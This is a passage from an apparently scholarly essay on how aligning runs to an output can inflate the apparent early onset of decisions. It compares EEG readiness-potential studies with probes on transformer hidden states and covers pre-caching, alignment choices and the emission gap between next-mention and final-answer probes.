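The same reviewer's main objection was that the claim of a late decision depends on finding no difference at earlier times, in a sample of only 15 people. Early signals are probably weaker than the burst of activity around the movement, so a classifier that detects the burst might still miss them. The reviewer also pointed out that the average AUC was slightly above 0.5 before the last tenth of a second, and that the averaged voltages in the two conditions visibly separate from about half a second before the movement. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these results don't clearly show that there was no difference. Some choices in processing the EEG may also have left avoidable noise in the data.

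*eLife* published the preprint unrevised, so the team's only answer is in the original text. The classifier did very well at the moment of movement, and it detected slow changes seconds ahead when the control was an earlier window. Its performance stopped improving after about 300 trials per person. A neural network gave similar results, as did a simple classifier that used only the slope of the signal in each window, which should reveal a slow ramp. Results were also similar for three more people who did a task closer to Libet's, with no pictures. The researchers also argue that any remaining differences between manual and automatic trials, such as expecting to feel one's finger move, should have made the two easier to tell apart.

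These are good reasons to think that the classifier was not weak, but they don't fully answer the objection. The reviewer noted that success with a biased comparison doesn't show that the classifier can detect a subtle, genuine signal. Another result in the preprint supports the objection. Participants knew from the cue whether each trial was manual or automatic. While the cue was on the screen, the classifier could distinguish the two kinds of trial, with individual AUCs peaking at about 0.65. In the seconds before the slide changed, it mostly could not, although the participants still knew. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues suggest that this knowledge remained in the brain in a form that EEG does not pick up. EEG could miss an early decision for the same reason.

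Another criticism, weaker than it seems, is that the half-second windows could make the useful information look more recent than it is. A score plotted at 0.1 seconds before the slide change uses data from 0.6 to 0.1 seconds before. But if activity 0.4 seconds before the slide change were enough to distinguish the conditions, windows ending 0.3 or 0.2 seconds before would contain it too, and their scores should also have been above chance. Repeating the analysis with shorter windows would settle how old the information is.

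### What remains open

Everyone in the experiment used the same finger, so it does not test whether left and right presses can be predicted. It is relevant to the scanner studies only because both involve the problem of selecting trials that end in a movement. It also does not measure when people became aware of deciding.

The second reviewer observed that manual and automatic trials differ in whether a movement happens, so the comparison concerns movement rather than intention. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) instead compared self-chosen movements with instructed ones. People waiting for a visual target could skip ahead when they chose in some blocks, and were told when to skip in others. EEG varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and this drop was larger before self-chosen skips. The EEG therefore differs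 between self-initiated and instructed actions, but that does not make the difference a sign of commitment.

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept that individual neurons might carry an early commitment that scalp recordings miss. Recordings in mice make this a real possibility. The 2025 preprint *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions* reports that single-neuron activity in eight brain areas predicted when a mouse would act, up to several seconds ahead. It describes a drive whose starting level and rate vary between trials and which can trigger the action without noise. This drive is closer to the early-decision model of Bogler and colleagues than to a random threshold crossing.

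## What carries over from brains to transformers

An early commitment in a brain could occur in neurons that nobody recorded, which is one reason the dispute over voluntary movement is hard to settle. Researchers can record every hidden state in a transformer, and they know exactly what each one depends on. That rules out some explanations that remain open for brains, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, which comes from how researchers line up the runs.

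### A hidden state adds nothing to its prefix

Because a hidden state depends only on its prefix and the model's fixed weights, anyone who has both can recalculate it. So if Y is the outcome, such as the final answer, and h is the hidden state,

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; prefix).

This is the data-processing inequality, a general rule that processing data cannot add information about something else. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied it to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proving that the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. BERT reads in both directions, so its state at an early word can reflect later words. Planning studies mostly use models that read left to right, whose hidden states are limited to the information in the prefix.

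In principle, the state loses no information about the prompt either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost any setting of the weights, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm recovers a text one token at a time, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded state, but it needs the states at every position. Recovering the whole text from the last state alone is possible in theory, though they leave an efficient method to future work.

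A probe on the hidden state can beat a classifier that sees only the text, even if the text and the state contain the same information, because that information can be easier to extract from the state. The prompt "17 × 24 =" determines the answer 408, but a classifier that counts words will not recover it. A simple probe might recover it from the hidden state once the model has done the multiplication. Probe accuracy can therefore rise along a text either because new words have made the outcome more predictable or because the model has computed something that the earlier words already determined.

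### Two runs with the same text have the same states

Suppose a researcher gives a model the carrot line a hundred times and samples a second line each time. Sixty runs end in "rabbit" and forty in "habit". At the line break, all hundred runs have the same text and so the same hidden states in every layer. A probe must therefore give the same prediction for all of them. The runs later diverge because of a random number generator outside the network, which no probe on the hidden states can read.

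A transformer therefore can't have made a choice specific to one run before that run's text diverges from the others. We can't conclude the same about a brain, because two trials never start from the same brain state, and the noise that tips a choice one way may itself be part of the recorded activity.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Every run had passed through the same state, so the answers could not have been reports of an earlier secret choice. The models could reliably keep a choice once it was in the text. When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. When he sampled a choice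 and wrote it into the conversation, later answers matched it in about 99 percent of cases.

Runs with the same prefix share a state, but that state can still favor one answer. If a model would answer "7" in 99 of 100 continuations of a prefix, it is reasonable to say that it had already committed to 7, but this would be true of every run from that prefix. Two runs of a transformer can therefore differ in early commitment only if their texts differ.

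Under greedy decoding, the prompt already determines the final answer, so if a probe scores poorly at the prompt and well later, the answer has only become easier to extract.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that identical prompts don't always give identical output, even with greedy decoding. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can change the last digits. Two runs with the same text may therefore have slightly different states, and the difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), changes in group size are the largest source of this variation, and software that makes the calculation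 independent of group size removes it. This is a small exception to the argument above, and researchers can eliminate it.

### Layers are not time

Some people look for a counterpart to the readiness potential in a model's layers. The forum post *large language models live in time* suggests that a model could "know" in its early layers what it will do, well before it generates the tokens. The post describes itself as brainstorming and proposes no experiment to check this idea.

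When a model generates text, it runs through all its layers to produce each token. Layer 5 runs before layer 30, but both run between one token and the next, so a signal at layer 5 of the token before "rabbit" is less than one token ahead of the word. To show that the model had chosen "rabbit" at the line break, a researcher has to find evidence at that position, in any layer. Plotting a probe's accuracy against layer shows how much processing the model does before the probe can read the target. Evidence of how long before the output the information was present has to come from plotting accuracy against token position.

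### The selection problem remains

A researcher who takes the hidden state sixteen tokens before the answer in every run is using later information about where the answer appears, and the states themselves do not contain that information.

Output-locked plots also leave out runs that never reach the output, because those runs have no position zero. Han and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens each, and only 670 runs produced a final letter. On a set of harder science questions, 15 of 198 did. The excluded runs may well include many in which the model kept changing direction, and leaving those out would make the model look more settled than it usually is. The plots also miss parts of the runs they include, since a model can discuss a candidate for several sentences and then drop it without naming it as the answer.

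The last ingredient is persistence. Text tends to stay on its subject, so the hidden states at nearby tokens share features. How long this lasts depends on the target. Ma and Rui had three models continue passages from a large mixed collection of text, and trained probes to predict the token a given number of positions ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were no longer clearly better than guessing from token frequency, in any layer of any model. Probes could probably tell which of two suspects a detective story is about, or which of four options a model is weighing, over a much longer span, because these are easier targets than an exact word.

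The walker's next position depended only on its current one, but a transformer can attend directly to something it wrote 500 tokens ago, so a candidate can disappear from the recent text and then return. A real model therefore has no single relaxation time. The walker's formulas don't give numbers for a real model, but they do suggest that slowly changing targets will produce early onsets.

### A writer who wavers between A and B

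A constructed example shows how much the alignment can add when the states are fixed functions of the text. A writer is comparing two candidates, A and B, and each step of the text is about one of them. At every step the writer switches to the other candidate with probability s, then stops with probability q and names the current candidate as the answer. Switching and stopping are both random, and the writer has no plan.

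If s = 0.1 and q = 0.02, the next step after one about A is another step about A with probability 88.2 percent, a step about B with probability 9.8 percent, the naming of A with probability 1.8 percent, or the naming of B with probability 0.2 percent. A language model trained on a large amount of such text would learn roughly these four probabilities. Nothing else in the prefix helps to predict what comes next, so by the data-processing inequality, nothing else in the hidden state does either.

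A probe reads the current candidate and uses it to predict the answer. To find its accuracy k steps before the answer, let d be the probability that the current candidate is the one named, minus the probability that it is the other one. At the answer itself, d is 1. Each step further back multiplies it by (1 − s) − s, or 1 − 2s. The output-locked accuracy is therefore

½ + ½(1 − 2s)ᵏ.

With s = 0.1 this gives 90 percent one step before the answer and 66 percent five steps before.

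In forward prediction, the probe sees the same candidate but nobody knows how far away the answer is. It comes in exactly k steps with probability q(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹. Averaging the output-locked accuracy over all distances with these weights, and writing r for 1 − 2s, gives a forward accuracy of

½ + ½ · qr / (1 − (1 − q)r).

For q = 0.02, this is 54 percent. The average wait for an answer is then 50 steps, and only about one moment in ten falls in the five steps before an answer, where the output-locked scores are high.

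| | Writer switches at 10% of steps | Writer switches at 2% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output-locked accuracy, 1 step before | 90% | 98% |
| Output-locked accuracy, 5 steps before | 66% | 91% |
| Output-locked accuracy, 20 steps before | 51% | 72% |
| Earliest step with accuracy above 55% | 10 steps before | 56 steps before |
| Forward accuracy, q = 0.02 | 54% | 66% |
| Forward accuracy, q = 0.2 | 72% | 91% |

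Both writers can still switch candidates at the last step, so neither is committed before the answer appears. Their apparent onsets differ by 46 steps only because one writer stays on a candidate longer than the other, much as the walker's onset depended on the size of the room.

Like the power to the walker's buttons, q has no effect on the output-locked curve. The researcher would get the same curve by picking a random step in the middle of the text as position zero and asking which candidate the writer was discussing there.

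In the last row of the table, answers come quickly compared with how long a topic lasts, so the current topic predicts the next answer and the two methods nearly agree. This suggests the problem should be worse for some studies than for others. A rhyme word comes at the end of a short line, so its distance from the line break is roughly predictable, and aligning to the rhyme adds little information. Aligning to a final answer adds much more, because the answer may come after a hundred tokens of reasoning or after five thousand, and the alignment reveals that it is exactly sixteen tokens away.

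### Other causes of an early rise

Output-locked accuracy can rise before the output for reasons that have nothing to do with selection or an early decision:

- The model has to encode the next word just before writing it, so a high score at the preceding token is almost guaranteed. This probably explains the brief spike that Han and colleagues found around the answer, which slowly changing topics alone would hardly produce.
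- The text may already give the answer away. Once a chain of thought has ruled out three of four options, a reader needs no access to the hidden states to predict the fourth. The words "His hunger was like a starving" don't leave many animals that rhyme with "grab it".
- Features that the model computes for the current word may also help to predict a later one. A model that is writing about a hutch and long ears needs those ideas for the sentence in hand, and a probe can use them to predict "rabbit" even if the model has prepared nothing for that word.

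The first two are fairly easy to check for. The third is harder because it concerns why the model computed something.

### Pre-computation or breadcrumbs

Training rewards a model for predicting each next token. But later positions attend to earlier ones, so training on an error at position 50 also adjusts the computation at position 20. A model can therefore, in principle, learn to compute something at position 20 that isn't useful until position 50. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. It calls the alternative breadcrumbs, where the model computes what helps with the next token and the result happens to be useful later as well.

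To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions could not change the computation at earlier ones. A myopic model can still attend to its past states, but training does not reward it for preparing them for later use. If breadcrumbs are enough, it should do almost as well as a normal model.

They first built a task that calls for preparation. The model receives a series of random numbers, and at random moments it has to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and output the sum. A small network can do this if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds them up later. In one version, the normal model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes found the sines in the normal model's hidden states at positions where they were not yet needed, so transformers can learn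 to pre-compute.

On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, the normal model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40 (lower is better). A model given only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of access to earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. However, the gap between normal and myopic models widened with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Many current models are far larger, and it is unknown how far the trend continues in them.

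A later study found a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues did. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on children's stories and measured a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for normal ones. The two studies used different models and texts, so their gaps are not directly comparable. The newer method also blocks more of the training signal, including the part that adjusts how earlier states are prepared for attention, which may account for some of the difference. Simple grammar did not need pre-caching, but a feature that tracked how far the story had progressed seemed to draw on it.

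Rofin and colleagues identified a third route, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation learned because it helps at one position also runs at others, where it may be useless. A probe could therefore read a candidate at an early token even though the candidate isn't useful there and the model isn't storing it for later.

They then asked which kind of feature lets a probe look ahead, this time in Gemma 2, an existing model with two billion parameters. They removed each of many features from its hidden states at one token and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also trained linear probes to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. Features that mattered mainly for later predictions contributed less to these probes than features that mattered for the next token. Rofin and colleagues call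 this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

It is good evidence about ordinary text over short distances, but it doesn't show that models never prepare a particular word. A model may need some pre-computation to write a coherent story even if most of what a look-ahead probe picks up is breadcrumbs. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's computation before its first output token reveals about the tokens that follow. For strings from an artificial grammar, the computation mainly held information about the next few tokens, but for path-finding the information extended much further. That would make sense if finding a path requires working out later steps before taking the first, though measuring the information cannot show why the model computed it.

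Some of the evidence for preparation comes from interventions. Maar and colleagues asked 23 models questions with answers such as "an eye" and altered the hidden states near the end of the question to steer them toward "heart". They looked for cases where the model also changed "an" to "a", which would mean that the coming noun had influenced the word before it. They report such cases, although the pattern was much less clear when the question itself strongly suggested the answer. Even a clear result can fit the breadcrumbs account, because a model about to write "a" or "an" can immediately use information about how the noun begins. The case for pre-caching is stronger when the altered state is at the last word of the question, since the next token there is only a question mark.

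### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have tested the time-locking effect on a transformer's hidden states. Han and colleagues come closest, but they compared two targets at the same positions, not two ways of aligning the same runs. The claim that the effect carries over from brain recordings is therefore an inference, based on a mathematical argument that applies to any persistent signal and on the fact that output-locked studies of language models select their data in the same way as the brain studies. The size of the effect in any published result is unknown.

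A researcher could test this directly without much difficulty by training a small transformer on text from the A-or-B writer, sampling new text from it, and plotting probe accuracy backward from each answer. If the model has learned the task well, the curve should be close to the formula, with about 66 percent accuracy five steps before the answer when s is 0.1. In a second model trained with s = 0.02, the onset should be dozens of steps earlier. Forward prediction from the same hidden states would give the comparison that output-locked plots lack. Running both analyses on a reasoning model whose switching and stopping rates nobody chose would be harder but more useful.

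## Choosing the outcome and the zero point

Researchers can often choose a better zero point without new data, by realigning the same runs. Before looking at any curves, they should decide which outcome to date, which words count as its appearance, and which runs to leave out. The onset in the slideshow experiment depended heavily on the rule for finding it, and someone who tries several rules on the same data may be tempted to report the earliest date.

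### The outcome and its alternatives

A probe distinguishes between possible outcomes, so the researcher has to list them, for example "rabbit" or "habit", or "odd" or "even". Without the alternatives, there is no chance level. The labels also have to match the outcome being studied. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, models answered yes/no questions by choosing option A or B, and the researchers randomized which letter meant "yes". They trained their probes on "yes" and "no". A probe trained on the letters would have predicted a different outcome, which the model might determine at a different time.

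With reasoning models, it is easy to confuse which answer the model will give with whether it is about to stop reasoning. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, sampled reasoning from three open models with 32 billion parameters each, on math, science and general-knowledge questions. In 84 to 89 percent of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times before it stopped. In such a run, the answer may be fixed by the first proposal and the decision to stop only at the last, possibly thousands of tokens later.

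### The output event

Choosing the output event is also harder when a model states its answer more than once. Suppose a model first writes that the answer is 12 at token 300, checks it several times, and states it again in its last line at token 1,500. If zero is the last line, a probe can probably read "12" from the activations more than a thousand tokens earlier, but the answer is already in the text by then. Zero has to be at token 300 to test whether the activations contained the answer before the model first wrote it.

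A single word can also mark different events. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" in a model's reasoning by whether it comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. A "wait" before the jump typically extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it typically introduces a check on something the model has already worked out. An average aligned to every "wait" would mix the two kinds of event.

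### Runs to leave out

Some exclusion rules use only the prefix. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. A probe uses the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer will be correct. The analysis excludes runs in which the model stated an answer within those 48 tokens, leaving 412 of 530. This rule can be applied at token 48, without seeing the rest of the run. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier given only the text of the prompt and those 48 tokens, though only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

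Other rules depend on how a run ends. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict how many tokens remained in a response. They used only responses that ended naturally, because the full length of a response cut off by the length limit is unknown. Cheng and colleagues likewise kept only runs that reached a final answer within 32,768 tokens. An observer of an unfinished run can't apply either rule, so the results hold only for runs that finish. A study should at least give the number of runs it removed.

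### Four ways to line up the runs

The usual choices of zero point differ in how much they assume about text the model has not yet written:

| Alignment | How it numbers positions | What it assumes about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Output-locked | Backward from the output event | That the event will happen, and exactly how many tokens away it is |
| Cue-locked | From something fixed before the outcome, such as the end of the prompt | Nothing about when the output will come |
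| Absolute position | Forward from the first token of the response | That the run lasts at least this long |
| Fraction of the finished text | From 0 at the start to 1 at the end | The total length |

**Cue-locked.** In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the researchers read one hidden state per question, at the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:". They did this for five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and sampled the answers. The state at the colon is the same however long the reasoning turns out to be, so time-locking to the answer cannot explain the high AUCs. The scores did depend on the task. The table compares them with how much written reasoning improved accuracy, averaged over the five models:

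| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning, in points | Probe AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | −0.2 | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 9.4 | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 9.7 | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The answer was less readable in advance on the tasks where reasoning helped. That makes sense if the models work out part of the answer as they write.

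Even when the score at the cue is near-perfect, the answer can still change. When the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of its answers on the anachronism task flipped. The models would not normally have written that reasoning, so their answers may still have been settled in ordinary runs. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis flipped at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

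*Internal Planning in Language Models* also counts forward, starting from the end of a prefix. For the artificial grammar, the researchers picked a random prefix length between 8 and 24 tokens and had a small model complete the sentence. They compressed the hidden states into short codes, then measured the mutual information between the code for the whole prefix and the code for the model's last-layer state at each later token. Ten tokens after the prefix, the mutual information had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value. Because the prefix length was random, the choice of position gives no information about what comes next.

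In their path-finding task, the model writes a route between a fixed start and a fixed goal. All routes in a set have the same length, so each stop is always the same distance from the prompt, and cue-locking and output-locking give the same result. On the shorter routes, the computation before the first output token carried more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backward from the goal, or that the second stop may be less uncertain.

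Cue-locking can also use a point inside the response, as long as an observer could recognize that point when it arrives. Rhyme studies use the line break this way.

**Absolute position.** *The Value Axis* (2026) tracks a direction in hidden states that is meant to reflect whether a model is on the right track. It averages the signal in 500-token bands, separately for math runs that contain a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on" and for runs that don't. The first band has 1,584 runs with such a phrase and 2,966 without; the second has 1,584 and 2,933, and the counts fall further as shorter runs end. The average can therefore change between bands even if the signal stays constant within every run. Longer runs also have more chances to include a "Wait", so the two groups probably differ in length.

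Position as a **fraction of the finished text** depends on the total length, which is known only at the end, so this scale isn't neutral even though no event sits at zero. Token 200 is halfway through a 400-token response and a fifth of the way through a 1,000-token one. If two sampled runs of these lengths share their first 200 tokens, the plot puts identical hidden states at two different places.

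Merzouk and colleagues found that a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt partly predict how long its response will be. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math problems, a probe on these states predicted the total length with an average error of 42 tokens, against 59 for always guessing the median. But when they sampled ten responses to each prompt, a response differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens on average. A probe that reads only the prompt can't predict that variation. Xu and colleagues found that hidden states at the start of the reasoning predicted its length poorly on most tasks. The exceptions were tasks such as digit counting, where a longer input leads to longer reasoning.

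Dong and colleagues plot their three-phase curve on this scale, dividing each story into equal segments up to the animal's name. The left end of the curve is therefore almost cue-locked, the right end is output-locked, and the middle is a mixture. Alignment can't explain the high accuracy at the start, but it could contribute to the rise at the end, where the model is about to write the name. The dip in the middle is ambiguous because Dong and colleagues appear to have reused probes trained on prompt states, which may work less well on states from the middle of a story. They also used greedy decoding, so the prompt had already fixed the animal, and the dip can't mean that the outcome had become less determined.

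### Averaging turns sudden changes into a ramp

Even when hidden states do contain the outcome early, an average over runs can misrepresent how and when it got there. Suppose the answer becomes readable all at once in every run, so that a probe choosing between two answers is at chance before that moment and always right afterward. Suppose also that this moment varies across runs, spread evenly from 1 to 20 tokens before the output.

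At k tokens before the output, the share of runs that have settled is (21 − k)/20. The probe is right in all of those and in half of the others, so its accuracy is

½ + ½ · (21 − k)/20.

| Tokens before the output | Share of runs settled | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 55% | 77.5% |
| 15 | 30% | 65% |
| 20 | 5% | 52.5% |

Average accuracy rises in a straight line even though the answer doesn't form gradually in any single run. If the onset is defined as the first point where average accuracy reaches 55 percent, it falls 19 tokens before the output. In the median run, the answer settled only about 10 tokens before the output.

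The gap can be much larger. If nine runs in ten settle at the last token and one in ten settles 50 tokens ahead, accuracy is 55 percent from 50 to 2 tokens ahead. The same threshold gives an onset of 50 tokens, although the typical run settles 1 token ahead.

The early signal here is real, unlike in the random walk, where selection could make a curve rise even though the signal did not predict the next outcome. The mistake is to treat the earliest runs as typical, and looking at individual runs helps avoid it. In the first example, ten tokens before the output, a well-calibrated probe would be 100 percent confident in 11 runs out of 20 and 50 percent confident in the other 9. If the answer formed gradually in every run, the probe might instead be 77.5 percent confident in each. The averages are the same, but a histogram of the probe's confidence would distinguish the two cases. Some studies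 report sudden commitment in single runs.

A different zero point can also remove the blur. If the answer becomes readable when the model finishes a particular calculation, setting zero at that calculation should give a step.

### Twelve tasks, and one without a ramp

Xu and colleagues found such a step. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they trained on their 12 tasks. Three tasks need an explicit procedure, such as counting digits or following links between points, five are math and logic problems, and four test knowledge or reading. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small network that transforms a hidden state and passes it to the model's own output layer to predict the final answer. They trained a separate probe for each layer and applied it to whole reasoning traces.

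The probes were close to chance on the three procedural tasks at the first few tokens of the reasoning, counted by absolute position. Their accuracy rose early on commonsense and general-knowledge questions, but on almost every task the best early probe was less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough "gist" of the answer, not the result of a plan.

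They also tested whether this gist was useful by stopping the reasoning and having the model answer directly whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. At one setting, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2 percent of the commonsense questions, 12.4 percent of the general-knowledge questions and none of the digit-counting questions. Average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points. The rule uses nothing after the fifth token, so the early signal on easy questions does not result from how the traces were aligned.

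For digit counting, they also aligned the analysis to the end. The probe on the smaller model stayed at chance until the last digit. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.94 after the last three digits. An analysis aligned to the end therefore doesn't always produce a long ramp. The prompt contained every digit, so the answer was fixed from the start, and the result is also good evidence that these models did not work ahead.

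The result from Xu and colleagues is weaker evidence that curves aligned to the end are safe in general. The model keeps track of whether the count so far is even or odd, which changes whenever the target digit appears. In the two strings of digits they print, the target makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14, so the count switches between even and odd at about half the steps, with almost no persistence. In the formula for the writer who wavers between A and B, a switching rate of 0.5 gives 50 percent accuracy one step before the answer, which is about what they found.

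If only one digit in ten were the target, the same formula would give 90 percent one digit before the end, 82 percent two digits before and 76 percent three digits before. The curve would have a ramp even though the model counted in the same way. Running the task with rarer targets would be an easy way to see how much persistence alone contributes. It would not test the whole time-locking effect, because the prompt already fixes how many digits remain.

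### The tokens before "Wait"

Researchers also align runs to the moment when a model interrupts itself. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they revise or check something, and a signal that appears shortly before that word could show what leads to it.

Whether the alignment causes trouble depends on the question. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, took 620 runs that contained the word "wait" and cut each one off just before the word first appeared. They estimated how much each of 32,768 features of the hidden state at the last remaining token raised or lowered the probability of "wait". Selecting only runs that contain the word does less harm here because they were asking what affects the next token rather than when the model decided to backtrack.

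In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) averaged an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model's hidden states at various offsets before backtracking, then subtracted the model's average state. This gave them a direction for each offset, which they added to the hidden states in new runs. The direction that caused the most backtracking came from roughly 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. They take this as a sign that the direction is causally relevant to the decision to backtrack.

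The offset does not establish when the model decides to backtrack. A version of the direction, used as a probe, was present across much of the text, including some places where the model did not backtrack, and was sometimes absent when it did. The window is therefore the best place to find a direction that can trigger backtracking, but it may be weak evidence of when the model normally begins to backtrack.

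In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) present a plot that looks much more like the readiness potential. They pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by altering its hidden states and collected 146 runs in which it corrected itself with phrases such as "Wait, that's not right". They aligned the runs to the start of the correction and averaged a set of features related to admitting mistakes. The average was low in the off-topic text, began to rise as the correction approached, and peaked shortly after the correction started. They write that this is consistent with the model recognizing its error.

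The rise would also appear if the features fluctuated and a correction was more likely when they happened to be high. The comparison group was 50 runs that answered correctly the first time, which shows what the features do when there is nothing to correct. Off-topic runs that never recovered would be a more informative comparison. There should be plenty, since only 7.4 percent of the altered responses in the main experiment contained a second attempt.

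Merzouk and colleagues compared 55 occurrences of "Wait" with matched ordinary positions. Their probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at the matched positions. But they measured the rise from the token before "Wait" to "Wait" itself, so the probe may simply be responding to the word, as they acknowledge. The rise therefore doesn't show that the model's activations already indicated a longer response before it wrote "Wait".

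Cheng and colleagues avoid much of this by setting zero at an answer proposal, a sentence after which the model could plausibly stop. At that point, an observer knows that a proposal has just occurred but not what will follow. Both outcomes are common enough to compare. A backtracking word follows at least half of the earlier proposals, but only about 2 percent or less of the last ones. Some hindsight remains, because the researchers checked by hand that the last proposal in every run was included.

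At each proposal, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The ratings were only weakly related to whether the model then stopped. Their rank correlation was 0.15, and the highest possible value was about 0.59 because the mix of outcomes was uneven. Yet adding a direction derived from those ratings lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. As in the experiments of Ward and colleagues, how strongly a signal could change the model's next step did not indicate how well it predicted that step.

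## Separating the next word from the final answer

Even with a better zero point, a probe for the final answer may detect only the word about to be written. A model that compares several candidates names them as it writes, and just before each name its hidden state must contain the information that produces that name. If the name is also the final answer, the probe will score well even if the model has not settled on an answer. Han and colleagues therefore look at positions where the model is about to name a candidate it will not choose. They call the candidate about to be named the imminent mention.

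Their output-locked curve shows why this is needed. Accuracy rose from chance sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion to .857 one token before it. Accuracy was also at chance halfway through the reasoning. The curve would look the same whether the model decided late or the probe picked up the word that was about to appear.

### Two probes at one position

The main test uses DecisionDepth, a set of generated puzzles with several candidates and one correct answer. Every candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so the wording doesn't give the answer away. The models reason in ordinary text and finish with an answer line. Qwen3.5-4B was correct in 98.7 percent of 1,040 runs, where guessing would give 18 percent. The check then goes as follows:

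1. In each correct run, find the first place where the model names a wrong candidate, called a distractor. Keep the run only if the model has not yet named the right answer in its reasoning. Take the hidden state at the token just before the distractor's name.
2. Train one probe to predict the candidate the model names next, and a second probe of the same design to predict the final answer. Both use the same hidden states.
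3. Work out what each probe would score by guessing.
4. Subtract each chance level from the accuracy and compare the results.

The condition in the first step matters because models often state their conclusion well before the official answer line. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 56 percent of the 1,557 audited answers to logic questions gave the correct conclusion before that line. Earlier versions of the paper had described a probe on the text before the line as working strictly before the answer.

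Each probe reduces the hidden state to four numbers and does the same to each candidate's vector, taken from the same layer of the same model. It scores each candidate by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, then picks the candidate with the highest score. For Qwen3.5-4B, this takes only 2 × 4 × 2,560 = 20,480 trained weights.

### The emission gap

With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention needs a stricter chance level. At these positions it is never the right answer, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer would already score 1/(K − 1). With five candidates the two levels are .20 and .25. The number of candidates varies between puzzles, so Han and colleagues average each level over the puzzles. The emission gap is

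(next-mention accuracy − average of 1/(K − 1)) − (final-answer accuracy − average of 1/K).

For Qwen3.5-4B this is (.966 − .234) − (.221 − .186) = .732 − .035 = .697. The published figure is .696, and the difference is presumably due to rounding.

Here are the results for the larger sets of positions, with chance levels in parentheses. The second task, logical deduction from the public BIG-Bench Hard collection, asks about the order of five or seven objects.

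| Model and task | Distractor mentions used | Positions | Next mention | Final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | Before the answer is named | 353 | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) | .696 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | First one anywhere | 883 | .776 (.236) | .232 (.187) | .511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | Before the answer is named | 308 | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) | .575 |
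| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | First one anywhere | 663 | .777 (.261) | .244 (.203) | .484 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | First one anywhere | 379 | .705 (.211) | .166 (.173) | .511 |

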